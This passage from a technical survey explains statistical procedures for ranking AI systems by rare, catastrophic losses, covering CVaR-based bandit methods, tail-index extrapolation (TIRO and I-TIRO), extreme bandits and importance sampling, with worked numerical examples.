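runs per system, where b is the cap, K the number of systems and Δ the smallest gap worth detecting. Two systems with a gap of 10 points need 600 runs each at 95% confidence. For CVaR, Kagrecha and colleagues quote an inequality for losses between 0 and b, which bounds the chance that the estimate is wrong by Δ or more:

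6 exp( −na(Δ/b)² / 11 ).

If both CVaR estimates are off by less than 5 points, a true gap of 10 points between the systems is enough to choose correctly. For CVaR at the 99% level, the inequality guarantees this accuracy after about 2.4 million runs of each system. But if one system loses 100 in 0.8% of runs and the other does so in 0.9%, their CVaRs are 80 and 90, and the variance formula suggests that about 46,000 runs of each are enough. Because the inequality is loose, a developer who uses it to plan a test would probably run far too many trials.

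If losses have no natural cap, a limit on a moment, such as the average squared loss, can replace it. Glynn and Juneja's method for means caps each observed loss at a level calculated from this limit. With a limit c on the average squared loss, the rule becomes 2c² ln((K − 1)/δ)/Δ⁴ runs per system, so halving the gap Δ multiplies the number of runs by 16 instead of four.

They recommend recording a loss above the level as the level itself. Many earlier methods set such a loss to zero, which causes four times as much bias in the worst case when the limit is on squared losses. Setting the largest losses to zero would be especially misleading in a search for catastrophes.

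### Eliminating systems under a fixed budget

Prashanth and colleagues adapted a standard elimination method for means into CVaR-SR, where SR stands for "successive rejects". With K systems, it has K − 1 phases. In each phase it runs all remaining systems equally often, estimates their CVaRs from all runs so far and removes the system with the highest estimate. The last system left appears to be the safest. A developer looking for the worst system would instead remove the one with the lowest estimate in each phase.

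By the end of phase k, each remaining system has had

n_k = (n − K) / [ (K + 1 − k)(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) ]

runs, rounded up, where n is the total budget. With four systems and 40,000 runs, the schedule is:

| Phase | Systems in the phase | Runs of each by the end | Losses in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6,316 | 63 |
| 2 | 3 | 8,421 | 84 |
| 3 | 2 | 12,631 | 126 |

An equal split would give every system 10,000 runs. CVaR-SR gives the last two systems about a quarter more, but it eliminates the first system using only 63 tail losses from each. If a system's danger lies in a few very large losses, its first 6,316 runs may contain none of them, and a search for the worst system could then discard it permanently.

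If every tail falls at least exponentially, the probability of false selection is at most

4K(K − 1) exp( −(n − K) a G / [ H (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) ] ).

H measures the difficulty of the problem. It is the largest value of i / min(Δ_i/2, Δ_i²/4) over the rivals, where Δ_i is the gap between the CVaR of the i-th safest system and that of the safest. When the gaps are small, halving them all therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. The constant G depends on the loss distributions but not on the gaps or the budget. Since the developer does not know G, they can conclude from the bound that the error falls exponentially, but they cannot use it to calculate how many runs they need.

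For heavier tails, Prashanth and colleagues propose an estimator that ignores very large losses early in the test. It requires a known upper limit u on the average of |L|^p, for some p above 1 and at most 2. In run i, it discards any loss above (ui / ln(1/δ))^(1/p). With p = 2, u = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the estimator would discard a loss of 1,000 in run 10 but keep it in run 10,000. This keeps one early accident from dominating the estimate. A developer looking for catastrophes should still read the transcript of any run whose loss the estimator discards.

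### When the tail parameters are unknown

The limits p and u usually come from data, so they may be wrong. Kagrecha and colleagues designed methods that find the right system in the long run whatever the limits are, as long as some moment of order greater than one is finite. These methods use successive rejects and can rank systems by CVaR alone or by a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR.

The first method caps each loss at n^q, where n is the number of runs of that system so far and q is between 0 and 0.5. A low cap makes the estimate stable but too small. Because the cap rises with n, this bias eventually disappears. The bound on the error probability has the form exp(−γT^(1−2q)), where T is the total budget and γ depends on the systems. With q = 0.3, ten times as many runs make the exponent about 2.5 times as large, compared with ten times under exponential decay.

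The cap does not depend on the unit used to measure losses. At q = 0.3, it is about 16 after 10,000 runs and 63 after a million. If several systems exceed a harm score of 16 in more than 1% of runs, they all get an estimated 99% CVaR of 16, and the method cannot tell them apart. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees good results only for sufficiently large budgets, but a developer would do better to rescale the losses first.

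The second method divides the runs into groups, estimates the CVaR in each group and takes the median. One enormous loss then distorts only one group's estimate. But the median also misses any danger that appears in fewer than half of the groups. With groups of 100 runs, it would almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

Kagrecha and colleagues compared the three methods on ten simulated systems, using CVaR at the 95% level and 50,000 repetitions for each budget. When losses were exponential, with a CVaR of 2.85 for the safest system and 3.00 for the rest, the plain and capped estimates did about equally well, and the median-based estimate did worse. When all systems had power-law tails, the plain estimate was clearly the worst.

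Another experiment tested what happens when the assumed limits are slightly wrong. The safest system had exponential losses and a CVaR of 2.55. The other nine had a CVaR of 3.00, and five of them had power-law tails. With correct values for the moment limit and the smallest gap, the method's formula gives a cap of about 13. With slightly wrong values, it gives a cap of 6.7, and the method performed very poorly.

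A cap of 6.7 hurts performance because it lowers the CVaR of the heavy-tailed systems from 3.00 to about 2.60 and leaves the safest system at 2.55, which removes nearly the whole gap. Adding T^0.3 to the wrong cap restored almost all of the lost performance. The experiment also shows that capping makes heavy-tailed systems look safer than they are, so a cap that is too low tends to hide the worst system.

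### A procedure for fixed confidence

Agrawal and colleagues developed a procedure that keeps running systems until it can name the one with the smallest CVaR at a chosen confidence. It assumes that every system satisfies

E[|L|^(1+ε)] ≤ B

for known positive numbers ε and B. Within this class of distributions, the lower bound on the average total number of runs is ln(1/(4δ))/V, where

V = max over shares of min over rivals j of min over x ≤ y of [ w_b U_b(y) + w_j D_j(x) ].

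Here b is the safest system. U_b(y) is the smallest divergence between b's true distribution and any distribution in the class whose CVaR is at least y. D_j(x) is the smallest divergence between rival j's true distribution and any distribution in the class whose CVaR is at most x. Together they measure how hard it is to rule out that b is as bad as j.

The two divergences differ because raising a CVaR takes only a small probability of a large loss, whereas lowering it means thinning the existing tail. B determines how small that probability can be for a given increase. A score capped at 100 has an average squared loss of at most 10,000. If the developer knows only this bound (ε = 1 and B = 10,000), one run in a million could still have a loss of 100,000, which would raise the 99% CVaR by 10 points. Ruling out that increase takes about 2.1 million runs, compared with 2,100 if the developer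 knows the cap.

The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Replace each system's observed distribution by the closest one that satisfies the limit B, since the observed losses may violate it.
2. Calculate the best shares for these distributions and choose the next runs accordingly, with a minimum number of runs for every system.
3. Let Z be the evidence, calculated as in V but with numbers of runs in place of shares, that the apparent safest system really has a smaller CVaR than each rival. Stop when Z reaches ln((K − 1)/δ) + 5 ln(n + 1) + 2, where n is the total number of runs so far, and name that system.

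The procedure is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, and its average number of runs matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero. A standard optimiser can find U_b(y) because the distributions with a CVaR of at least y form a convex set, but D_j(x) is harder to calculate because the set of distributions with a CVaR of at most x is not convex. Agrawal and colleagues solve this problem by using the minimisation formula for CVaR. Once they fix t, the condition becomes linear and the remaining problem is convex, so they solve it for one value of t after another.

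The function being minimized over t can have several local minima. The bisection search used to minimize it might stop at the wrong one, but this had no observed effect on the error probability. Computing time grows with the square of the number of runs. If the procedure updates the shares only at widely spaced times, computing time grows almost linearly, but the procedure requires somewhat more runs.

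In the main experiment, three heavy-tailed systems had CVaRs of −0.14, 0.97 and 1.55. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average number of runs was close to the lower bound, especially after the bound was adjusted for the stopping threshold. At 95% confidence, this adjustment raises the bound from about 80 runs to about 2,200. The experiment used the average over the worst 40% of runs, which is much broader than the tail that matters for catastrophic outputs.

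Further experiments showed that the number of runs depends strongly on B, which cannot be determined from test data. Two distributions can be practically indistinguishable and still have very different moments, for the same reason that a hidden loss can reverse a ranking. Agrawal and colleagues suggest estimating the moment from the data and multiplying it by a generous factor, and they accept that this will sometimes fail. That may be reasonable for stock returns, which have long records, but it is harder to justify for a new model whose worst behaviour nobody has seen.

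A developer who is confident that the systems follow a simple family of distributions can avoid most of this work by comparing means. In many families with a single parameter, such as the exponential, the system with the smallest mean also has the smallest CVaR. For the two exponential systems with means of 10 and 11, comparing means takes about 1,200 runs, instead of 7,600 for comparing CVaR.

Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, extended the fixed-confidence approach to entropic value-at-risk, an upper bound on CVaR that gives even more weight to the largest losses:

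EVaR = min over z > 0 of ln(E[e^(zL)]/a) / z.

Their version of Track-and-Stop assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1, and also matches the lower bound as δ approaches 0. A developer with a capped harm score could use it without guessing a moment limit.

### CVaR in tests of language models

Researchers have used CVaR mainly to describe and train language models, and less often to choose between them. Abhishek and colleagues propose excluding every model whose CVaR exceeds a set tolerance. In their results, a tolerance of 4 would admit five of the 11 models. They sort models into tiers instead of ranking them strictly, because some uncertainty intervals overlap. Each 95% CVaR depends on about the worst 45 of 901 prompts.

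CVaR also depends on the scale of the loss. Abhishek and colleagues combine several kinds of harm into a score H between 0 and 1 and use −ln(1 − H) as the loss. On this scale, a rise in H from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as a rise from 0 to 0.9, so small differences between very high scores can have a large effect on CVaR. Without the logarithm, ten of the 11 models have CVaRs between 0.96 and 1. Apart from ties, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B swap places in the ranking.

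*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) shows how much a few responses contribute to the CVaR of toxicity scores. For Llama 2 7B, the CVaR was about 0.81 without the most toxic 1% of responses and about 0.58 without the most toxic 5%.

Bourigault and colleagues tried to estimate CVaR with fewer model calls by testing the steps of a workflow separately. In one experiment, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then reviewed its answer several times. Each review prompt depended only on the latest answer and the model's stated confidence, so the experimenters could start from any combination of the two. Their method first samples every possible prompt equally, then gives more queries to the prompts whose random answers most affect the estimated CVaR.

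If the first sample misses a rare but important answer, the method gives too few queries to the prompt that produces it. With six calls per workflow, the basic version had a larger squared error than equal sampling for two of six models. A second version, which bases half of the allocation on how often the workflow reaches each prompt, reduced the error to 6–9% of the error from equal sampling. The experiments replayed fixed answer distributions and measured the error of the CVaR estimates, so they do not show how often the method would pick the wrong system.

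Bourigault and colleagues also extend the result for rare yes-or-no failures to losses of any size. They prove that when fewer than a fraction a of runs have any loss, CVaR is the mean loss divided by a. In their tests on questions about financial reports, where the model rarely made errors, an allocation designed for the mean did better than the one designed for CVaR in 15 of 16 settings.

A developer therefore needs a tail fraction small enough for CVaR to differ from the mean, but large enough to contain a useful number of runs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train one model that users can set to different CVaR levels, but leaves open how to choose the level. For a one-in-a-million tail, a million runs contain only one tail loss on average. Ahn and Kim therefore rank systems by the tail index, which they estimate from less extreme losses,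 instead of estimating CVaR directly.

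## Ranking extreme losses by extrapolating the tail

A test of 10,000 runs contains about 1,000 losses in the worst tenth, but usually none at the one-in-a-million level. If the tail keeps the same shape between these two levels, a developer can use the 1,000 moderate losses to estimate how fast it falls, and rank systems by that speed without having seen a catastrophe. If the shape changes, the ranking may be wrong.

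### When the family of distributions is known

In 2023, Ahn and Kim assumed that the developer knows which family of distributions the losses follow, but not its parameters. In many common families, a single quantity, which they call the tail parameter, determines which system exceeds a very high threshold more often. It is the mean for exponential losses, the scale for gamma losses and the variance for normal losses. For Pareto losses, which exceed x with a probability proportional to x^(−k), it is 1/k. They get these results by transforming each family into gamma distributions, for example by taking half the squared distance from the mean for normal losses.

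The developer estimates the tail parameter from all the runs, so the decay rate of the probability of false selection no longer depends on the threshold. The earlier example had ten exponential systems, the safest with a mean of 2 and the others with a mean of 3. With runs split equally among the systems, comparing estimated means gives a decay rate of 0.0041 per run. Counting losses above a threshold gives 0.0009 at a threshold of 11 and 0.000004 at a threshold of 30, a loss that each riskier system exceeds once in 22,000 runs.

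Ahn and Kim tested their procedure on ten systems from each of six families, with failure probabilities between 1.5% and 6% at the lower of two thresholds. It made fewer errors than the alternatives in every family. Dividing the runs in the estimated best proportions and ranking systems by their failure counts was often no better than dividing the runs equally and ranking by the tail parameter. Ahn and Kim expect counting to do better at low thresholds, but leave open the threshold at which ranking by the tail parameter becomes more accurate.

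The tail parameter determines which system is worse only at sufficiently high thresholds, which may be above the one that matters. Suppose one system has normal losses with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has normal losses with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12. The second has the larger tail parameter, but it is worse only at thresholds above 110, which each system exceeds once in 3.5 million runs. The developer may also assume the wrong family of distributions, which is why Ahn and Kim dropped the assumption of a known family in their 2025 paper.

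### The tail index

The later method assumes only that the tail eventually behaves like a power law. Formally, the loss distribution must be regularly varying, which means that for some positive number β and every x > 0,

P(L > tx) / P(L > t) → x^(−1/β) as t grows.

Far enough out, doubling the threshold therefore divides the probability of exceeding it by a constant factor, which depends on the tail index β. If β is 0.5, the factor is 4, and if β is 0.25, it is 16. Many textbooks call 1/β the tail index instead, so that a larger value means a lighter tail. Pareto, Cauchy and Student's t distributions are all regularly varying.

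To estimate β, Ahn and Kim use the ratio estimator, which Goldie and Smith introduced in 1987. The developer picks a moderately high level γ and averages ln(L/γ) over the losses above it. This works because, among these losses, the probability that ln(L/γ) exceeds y is close to e^(−y/β), so the logarithms roughly follow an exponential distribution with mean β.

For example, suppose two systems have had 100 runs each, and each has had five losses above γ = 10:

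| System | Losses above 10 | ln(L/10) | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11, 12, 14, 20, 40 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.34, 0.69, 1.39 | 0.54 |
| Second | 11, 12, 13, 15, 18 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.41, 0.59 | 0.31 |

Both systems have losses above 10 in 5% of runs. Extending the two power laws to a threshold of 100 gives failure probabilities of about 7 in 10,000 for the first system and 3 in 100,000 for the second, although neither has had a loss close to 100.

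Five losses are far too few for such a conclusion. The estimate of β has a relative standard error of about 1/√m, where m is the number of losses above γ. With five losses this is 45%, and the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. With 100 losses above γ the error falls to 10%, but its effect on the estimated probability grows as the event gets rarer. A 10% error changes that probability by a factor of about 1.6 for an event 100 times rarer than exceeding γ, and about 2.5 for an event 10,000 times rarer.

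### Why the four measures agree far out

In the first section, the failure probability, expected excess loss, quantile and CVaR could each lead to a different choice of system. Ahn and Kim prove that if the losses are regularly varying and one system has the smallest tail index, that system is the safest by all four measures in the far tail.

The failure probability P(L > ν) falls roughly like ν^(−1/β), so the system with the smallest β has the smallest failure probability at every sufficiently high threshold. The expected excess loss adds up these probabilities over all thresholds above ν, which preserves the order. The quantile exceeded in a fraction a of runs grows roughly like (1/a)^β as a shrinks, so for small enough a it is also smallest for that system. CVaR averages this quantile and all the more extreme ones, so it is smallest for the same system too. The excess loss and CVaR also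 require a finite mean, which is guaranteed when β is below 1 and impossible when β is above 1.

The agreement may begin only at very high thresholds. Suppose system M exceeds 10 in 10% of runs and has a tail index of 0.4, while system H exceeds 10 in only 1% of runs and has an index of 0.5. If both follow exact power laws, H is worse only at thresholds above 1,000, which each system exceeds once in a million runs. At a threshold of 100, M fails about three times as often as H. A developer who cares about losses above 100 but selects by the tail index alone would wrongly choose M as the safer system, and collecting more runs would make that error more likely.

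### The TIRO procedure

Ahn and Kim's procedure, Tail-Index-based Rate-Optimal (TIRO), works with a fixed budget of T runs. It sets γ separately for each system so that a fraction T^(−(1−r)) of losses lies above it, where r is between 0.5 and 1. With r = 0.8, the estimator uses the largest 16% of losses when the budget is 10,000 runs and the largest 6% when it is a million. The fraction shrinks because the power law holds only in the limit of large losses, but the number of losses used still grows with T.

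For fixed shares w_i, the probability of false selection is then approximately exp(−T^r R), where

R = min over rivals i of [ w_b D(θ, β_b) + w_i D(θ, β_i) ],

D(θ, β) = θ/β − ln(θ/β) − 1.

Here b is the safest system, and θ = (w_b + w_i)/(w_b/β_b + w_i/β_i) is the value at which the two estimated tail indices are most likely to be equal. The formula has the same structure as the one for means, and D measures how unlikely each estimate is to reach θ.

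Comparing tail indices can require far fewer runs than counting extreme losses. Suppose two systems each exceed a loss of 10 in 10% of runs and follow exact power laws above that level, with tail indices of 0.25 and 0.5. Their probabilities of exceeding 1,000 are then one in a billion and one in 100,000, respectively. If runs are split equally between the systems, comparing estimated tail indices takes about 500 runs in total, with about 50 losses above 10, to bring the approximate probability of selecting the wrong system below 5%. Counting losses above 1,000 takes about 610,000 runs to reach the same target.

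Since the tail indices are unknown, TIRO estimates them as it goes:

1. Run every system a fixed number of times, such as 100.
2. Update each γ and calculate the ratio estimates. The system with the smallest estimate becomes the provisional safest.
3. Put the estimates into R and find the shares that make it as large as possible.
4. Divide the next batch of runs so that the total numbers of runs come as close as possible to these shares.
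5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then name the system with the smallest estimate.

A developer looking for the worst system would pick the one with the largest estimate and treat it as b in the formula. Ahn and Kim prove that TIRO's shares converge to the best ones. But the decay formula assumes fixed shares, so the proof does not establish how fast the adaptive procedure's error falls.

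### When tail indices are tied

TIRO fails if two systems share the smallest tail index, as when one always loses 10% more than the other. Both estimates then converge to the same value, and the probability of false selection stays at one half or more, however large the budget.

The improved version, I-TIRO, also uses the height of the tail. Let Q be a system's 90% quantile, which even a modest test can estimate well. Extending the power law from there gives

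P(L > ν) ≈ 0.1 (Q/ν)^(1/β),

quantile exceeded in a fraction a of runs ≈ Q (0.1/a)^β.

I-TIRO selects by the first formula if the developer ranks systems by failure probability or excess loss, and by the second if the developer ranks them by quantile or CVaR. The first formula also corrects the mistake about M and H, whose 90% quantiles are 10 and 3.2. At a threshold of 100, it gives failure probabilities of 3 in 10,000 for M and 1 in 10,000 for H, which is the right order.

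Systems with similar tail risk still take many runs to rank. Suppose both have a tail index of 0.225 and one loses 10% more than the other, so their true one-in-a-million quantiles also differ by 10%. In computing ln Q, the formula multiplies any error in the estimated tail index, β, by ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The two estimates of β must therefore agree to within about 0.008. For a 95% chance of the right order, each system needs about 4,000 losses in its worst tenth, or 40,000 runs.

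Ahn and Kim's general bound on I-TIRO's error is uninformative when the smallest indices are tied, because R is then zero. For quantiles, they prove separately that the error still falls almost as fast as without a tie if the levels become more extreme as the budget grows and the tails approach their power laws quickly enough.

I-TIRO also adjusts r during the test. A larger r uses more losses, which reduces noise, but it includes less extreme losses, for which the power law may not hold. With 10,000 runs, for example, raising r from 0.75 to 0.85 changes the sample from the worst 10% of losses to the worst 25%. Before each batch, the procedure tries the current r and the values 0.05 above and below it, and keeps the one with the largest estimated T^r R. This favours values of r that clearly separate the estimates, but it doesn't check whether the power law holds, so the procedure could choose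 a biased r. Ahn and Kim do not guarantee that it finds the best value.

### Experiments with ten systems of equal mean

Ahn and Kim compared the procedures on ten systems with Pareto, Student's t or Fréchet losses. Within each family, all ten systems had the same mean, so comparing average losses could not identify the safest. The Pareto systems had tail indices from 0.225 to 0.45, in steps of 0.025.

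One benchmark counted losses above a threshold and set the shares by Glynn and Juneja's formula for yes-or-no outcomes. The other was a version of Adaptive Quantile Divergence, which selects by sample quantiles. Over 10,000 simulated tests per setting, TIRO and I-TIRO made fewer errors than both benchmarks, and their lead grew with the budget. I-TIRO usually did better than TIRO, but TIRO did better for Student's t losses at the lower threshold.

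In a second set of experiments, the tenth system was a copy of the safest with every loss 10% larger. I-TIRO still beat the benchmarks in every setting, but the tie hurt TIRO's performance. All of these distributions satisfy the regular variation assumption, so the experiments don't test how the procedures perform when it fails.

### Does counting really fail every time?

Ahn and Kim also consider a threshold that grows with the budget T, roughly as T^c. They prove that if c is larger than the second-smallest tail index, the probability of selecting the wrong system tends to 1 when selecting by the count of losses above the threshold, and to 0 when selecting by tail index.

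A system with tail index β exceeds such a threshold about T^(1−c/β) times. If β is smaller than c, this number goes to zero as T grows. The safest and second-safest systems then both have no losses above the threshold, so their estimated failure probabilities are both zero. The proof counts this tie as a false selection, although a developer who broke ties at random would sometimes pick the right system.

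With random tie-breaking, the error tends to 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of systems whose tail index is below c. For the ten Pareto systems and c = 0.36, six systems end up with no exceedances and the other four with a growing number. The developer can rule out the four and choose among the six, so the error tends to 5/6. If c is above every tail index, all ten counts are zero and the error is 9/10, the same as for a blind guess. Counting therefore becomes uninformative but not systematically wrong, and when every count is zero, the developer can see that the test has not distinguished the systems.

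The theorem also requires the threshold to rise as the budget grows. At a fixed threshold, enough runs will produce exceedances, and the error of counting them then falls exponentially in T. The error of the tail index falls more slowly, like exp(−T^r R) with r below 1. Ahn and Kim acknowledge that conventional methods may be preferable at low thresholds.

The result is weaker for quantiles and CVaR because continuous losses almost never tie. For these measures, the tail index has the smaller error at large enough budgets if the tail fraction a shrinks faster than 1/√T. With 10,000 runs, that roughly means levels rarer than 1 in 100, but a theorem about the limit does not guarantee an advantage at any particular budget.

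Counting failures stays informative at larger values of c in a search for the worst system than in a search for the safest, because the worst system is the first to exceed the threshold. For the Pareto systems, counting becomes uninformative in a search for the worst when c is larger than the largest tail index, 0.45, and in a search for the safest when c is larger than the second-smallest, 0.25. At a threshold of 100, the worst of these systems fails once in 105,000 runs and the second safest once in 316 million. A developer looking for the worst system therefore has less need to extrapolate, although separating it from the second worst, which fails once in 187,000 runs, would still take a few million runs of each.

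### Extreme bandits

Researchers who study extreme bandits look for heavy tails to collect the largest possible single value within n runs. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, give the example of finding a compromised computer in a network by its bursts of activity. They measure success by extreme regret, the expected maximum from running the best source n times minus the expected maximum the procedure finds.

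For a source whose tail is close to C x^(−1/β), with β below 1, the expected maximum of n runs is approximately

(nC)^β Γ(1 − β),

where Γ is the gamma function. Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates β and C for each source, calculates an optimistic value of this expression and runs the source with the highest value. In one experiment, the source with the heaviest tail returned 0 in 80% of runs and had a mean of 2.2, while another had a lighter tail and a mean of 3. A standard algorithm that seeks the highest mean eventually concentrated on the second source and did worse than ExtremeHunter.

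The best source depends on the number of runs, n. By the formula above, system H has a higher expected maximum than system M only after about 175,000 runs. Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017), in *Max K-armed bandit*, prove that the source with the largest tail index always has the highest expected maximum once n is large enough. They also show that a simpler algorithm, which first runs every source equally often and then commits to the one that looks best, has the same guarantee as ExtremeHunter. The guarantee requires a very large n, because the first phase takes on the order of (ln n)^6 runs per source with the setting from Carpentier and Valko's experiments. For n = 10,000, that is about 610,000 runs per source, ignoring an unknown constant factor.

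Without assumptions about the tails, no algorithm can guarantee such results. In *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015) construct sources whose ranking keeps changing as n grows. For any algorithm, there are K such sources on which it repeatedly needs about K times as many runs to do as well as someone who knew the best source for each n.

Comparing the largest observed values is an unreliable way to rank systems by tail risk. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) shows that the bound on the chance of a wrong order falls only like n^(−g), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of runs and g is the ratio of the larger tail index to the smaller, minus 1. For indices of 0.5 and 0.4, g is 0.25, so cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many runs. The paper proposes dividing each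 system's runs into batches, taking the maximum of each batch and comparing the medians of these maxima across systems. Once the batches are large enough, the chance of a wrong order falls exponentially with the number of batches. The method works for both exponential and power-law tails.

However, the median of the maxima, like the largest observed loss, does not extrapolate. With batches of 1,000 runs, it ranks systems by the loss each exceeds once in about 1,440 runs.

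Testers who search several models for the most harmful output they can find face an extreme-bandit problem. They can succeed without learning which model is the worst. A developer deciding which model to withdraw needs to know this, and extreme regret does not measure the chance of identifying the wrong model.

### Ceilings and light tails

A harm score capped at 100 cannot be regularly varying, because it has zero probability of exceeding 100. The ratio estimator still returns a positive number. For example, if the losses above 50 are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the estimate with γ = 50 is 0.39. The fitted power law then implies that 2.8% of these losses exceed 200, which is impossible.

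In *Put CASH on Bandits*, Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025) found this mismatch in practice when choosing which type of machine-learning model to tune. They attribute the poor results of existing extreme-bandit methods largely to the performance scores, which had upper limits and clustered near them. Their algorithm, MaxUCB, adds a bonus for rarely tried options to the best score seen so far, and it relies on the options having different maximum scores. If two AI models can both reach a harm score of 100, the developer again has to count how often each one does.

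Rescaling the score does not help much either. For example, the loss 1/(100 − score) has no upper limit, but its tail index is 1 for every system whose scores have a positive, finite density just below 100, so those systems all tie.

Light tails, such as those of normal and exponential distributions, cause a less visible failure. They fall faster than any power law, and Ahn and Kim state that their approach does not work for them. Consider a system with exponential losses with a mean of 10, and another with the same losses plus 40 in every run. The second is plainly worse, but its relative spread is smaller, and the ratio estimator measures relative spread. Using the largest 10% of losses gives these results:

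| System | Estimated tail index | Extrapolated one-in-a-million quantile | True quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.32 | 960 | 138 |
| Exponential plus 40 | 0.14 | 312 | 178 |

TIRO and I-TIRO would both rank the second system as safer. A developer can check for this problem by repeating the estimate at higher levels. For the first system, the estimate drops from 0.32 to 0.18 when only the largest 1% of losses count, whereas for a power law it would stabilize. But the check needs many runs, because the higher level leaves only a tenth as many losses.

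### Dangers outside the observed range

Even a stable estimate does not show that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Suppose a system's losses exceed 10 in 10% of runs and follow a power law with a tail index of 0.25, except that one run in a million loses 10,000. The large loss never appears in 99% of tests with 10,000 runs. The extrapolated probability of a loss above 1,000 is one in a billion, but the true probability is a thousand times higher.

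Statistical theory usually handles this by assuming how quickly the tail approaches a power law. ExtremeHunter needs a lower bound on that speed as an input. Carpentier and Valko cite a proof that no test can reliably distinguish between two possible speeds for all distributions in their model, so the lower bound has to come from outside the data. Ahn and Kim's basic method assumes no particular speed, but its guarantees are then only asymptotic and do not bound the error of a given test.

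The most serious difficulty for AI models is that catastrophes may differ in kind from moderate harms. Under regular variation, moderate and extreme losses follow the same law. This is plausible if they share a cause, as when a call centre's long and very long waits both come from overload. But a language model's rude answers and its instructions for making a weapon may have little in common. The ratio estimator then measures the kind of harm that dominates just above γ, even though the ranking depends on the kind that dominates much further into the tail.

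In the four-configuration example, D had the most everyday faults and the fewest catastrophes. If its everyday faults also had the heaviest tail, extrapolating the harm score would rank D as the worst system, although it is the safest. More runs would reduce the noise in the estimated tail index but would not correct this error. Extrapolating from graded near misses of the catastrophe itself, such as partial instructions for a weapon, would be more reliable, but only if near misses become complete failures at a similar rate in every system.

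If the only record is whether a catastrophe occurred, the developer has no tail of losses to extrapolate and needs either another graded quantity, such as the elicitation probabilities of different queries, or a way to make failures more frequent during testing.

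## Importance sampling and splitting inside a selection procedure

A developer who controls the test inputs can make failures more frequent and then correct the results for that change. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that produces more failures and gives each failure a smaller weight. Splitting breaks the path to a rare outcome into a series of less rare danger levels. Both methods can cut the number of runs needed for a comparison by a factor of a hundred or more. However, a system looks safe if the test misses its main failures.

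### Weighting the failures

Let f(u) be the probability that input u occurs in deployment, and let I(u) be 1 if the system fails on u and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of I(u) f(u) over all inputs. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive the importance sampling estimator by multiplying and dividing each term by g(u), the probability of drawing u in the test:

p = Σ I(u) f(u) = Σ I(u) r(u) g(u), where r(u) = f(u)/g(u).

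The last sum is the average of I(u) r(u) over inputs drawn from g, where r(u) is called the likelihood ratio. The tester can therefore draw n inputs from g, add up the weights r(u) of those that cause a failure, and divide by n. The estimate is correct on average as long as g can produce every input on which the system can fail.

Suppose a model fails only on one category of prompts. That category makes up 26 in every 100,000 prompts, and 1 in 26 of the model's answers to it is a failure, so the model's overall failure probability is 1 in 100,000. If the tester draws prompts only from this category, each failure has a weight of 0.00026. A test of 2,600 runs then produces about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00026 / 2,600, or 1 in 100,000. With plain counting, 2,600 runs would usually produce no failures.

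The usual measure of precision is the relative error, the standard deviation of an estimate divided by the probability it estimates. For a single run of plain counting it is √((1 − p)/p), which is 316 when p is 10⁻⁵, and for a single weighted run in the example it is 5. The variance per run is therefore 10⁻⁵ for plain counting and 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for weighted runs, about 4,000 times less. Because the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, reaching 10% takes ten million plain runs or 2,500 weighted ones.

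If each input either always or never causes a failure, the best choice of g is f restricted to the failing inputs. Every run then fails and has weight p, so a single run would give p exactly. As Beck and Zuev point out, nobody can compute this distribution without already knowing p, but methods that search for a good g can still use it as a target.

The best sampling distribution g changes slightly for a language model that samples its answers, because the same prompt sometimes causes a failure and sometimes doesn't. If h(u) is the chance of a failure on prompt u, the variance is smallest when g(u) is proportional to f(u)√h(u). The tester should sample a prompt that fails 4% of the time only twice as often as one that fails 1% of the time, relative to how often each appears in deployment. Some randomness remains unless the tester also changes how the model samples its tokens.

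### Weighted runs in the allocation rule

A selection procedure can compare weighted estimates in the same way as means. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of one weighted run of system i, c_i its cost and N_i the number of runs. For two systems, the difference between the estimates has variance σ_A²/N_A + σ_B²/N_B. The cheapest way to reach a given variance is to make N_i proportional to σ_i/√c_i. The total cost is then approximately

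z² (σ_A√c_A + σ_B√c_B)² / (p_A − p_B)²,

where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of the wrong order. In the running example, configuration A fails in 2 of 10,000 runs and B in 1 of 10,000. If a good sampler gives each a relative error of 5 per run, the formula gives these numbers:

| Method | Runs of A | Runs of B | Total cost in plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 92,000 | 65,000 | 158,000 |
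| Weighted runs | 406 | 203 | 609 |
| Weighted runs, with B four times as expensive | 541 | 135 | 1,082 |

The savings do not contradict the second section's lower bound of 250,000 runs for this pair. That bound assumes all test inputs come from the deployment distribution, whereas importance sampling also uses knowledge of where failures occur and how common those inputs are.

With more than two systems, the best plan equalises the evidence against each rival of the leader b, measured by

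(p_b − p_i)² / (σ_b²/N_b + σ_i²/N_i).

Runs therefore go to systems whose estimates are noisy or close to the leader's. If all four configurations have a relative error of 5 per run, identifying A as the worst takes about 600 runs, nearly all of A and B. Identifying D as the safest takes about 400, of which C gets 39%, A and B 29% each, and D 4%. These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough for so few runs. Under plain counting, the safest system was harder to find than the worst. With equally good samplers, rarity no longer matters, and the safest system is easier to find because D differs from C by a factor of ten, while A and B differ only by a factor of two.

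However, building a sampler for D would require finding the inputs that cause a one-in-a-million failure, and that search also uses runs. For A and B, importance sampling is worthwhile only if finding both samplers takes fewer than about 157,000 plain runs.

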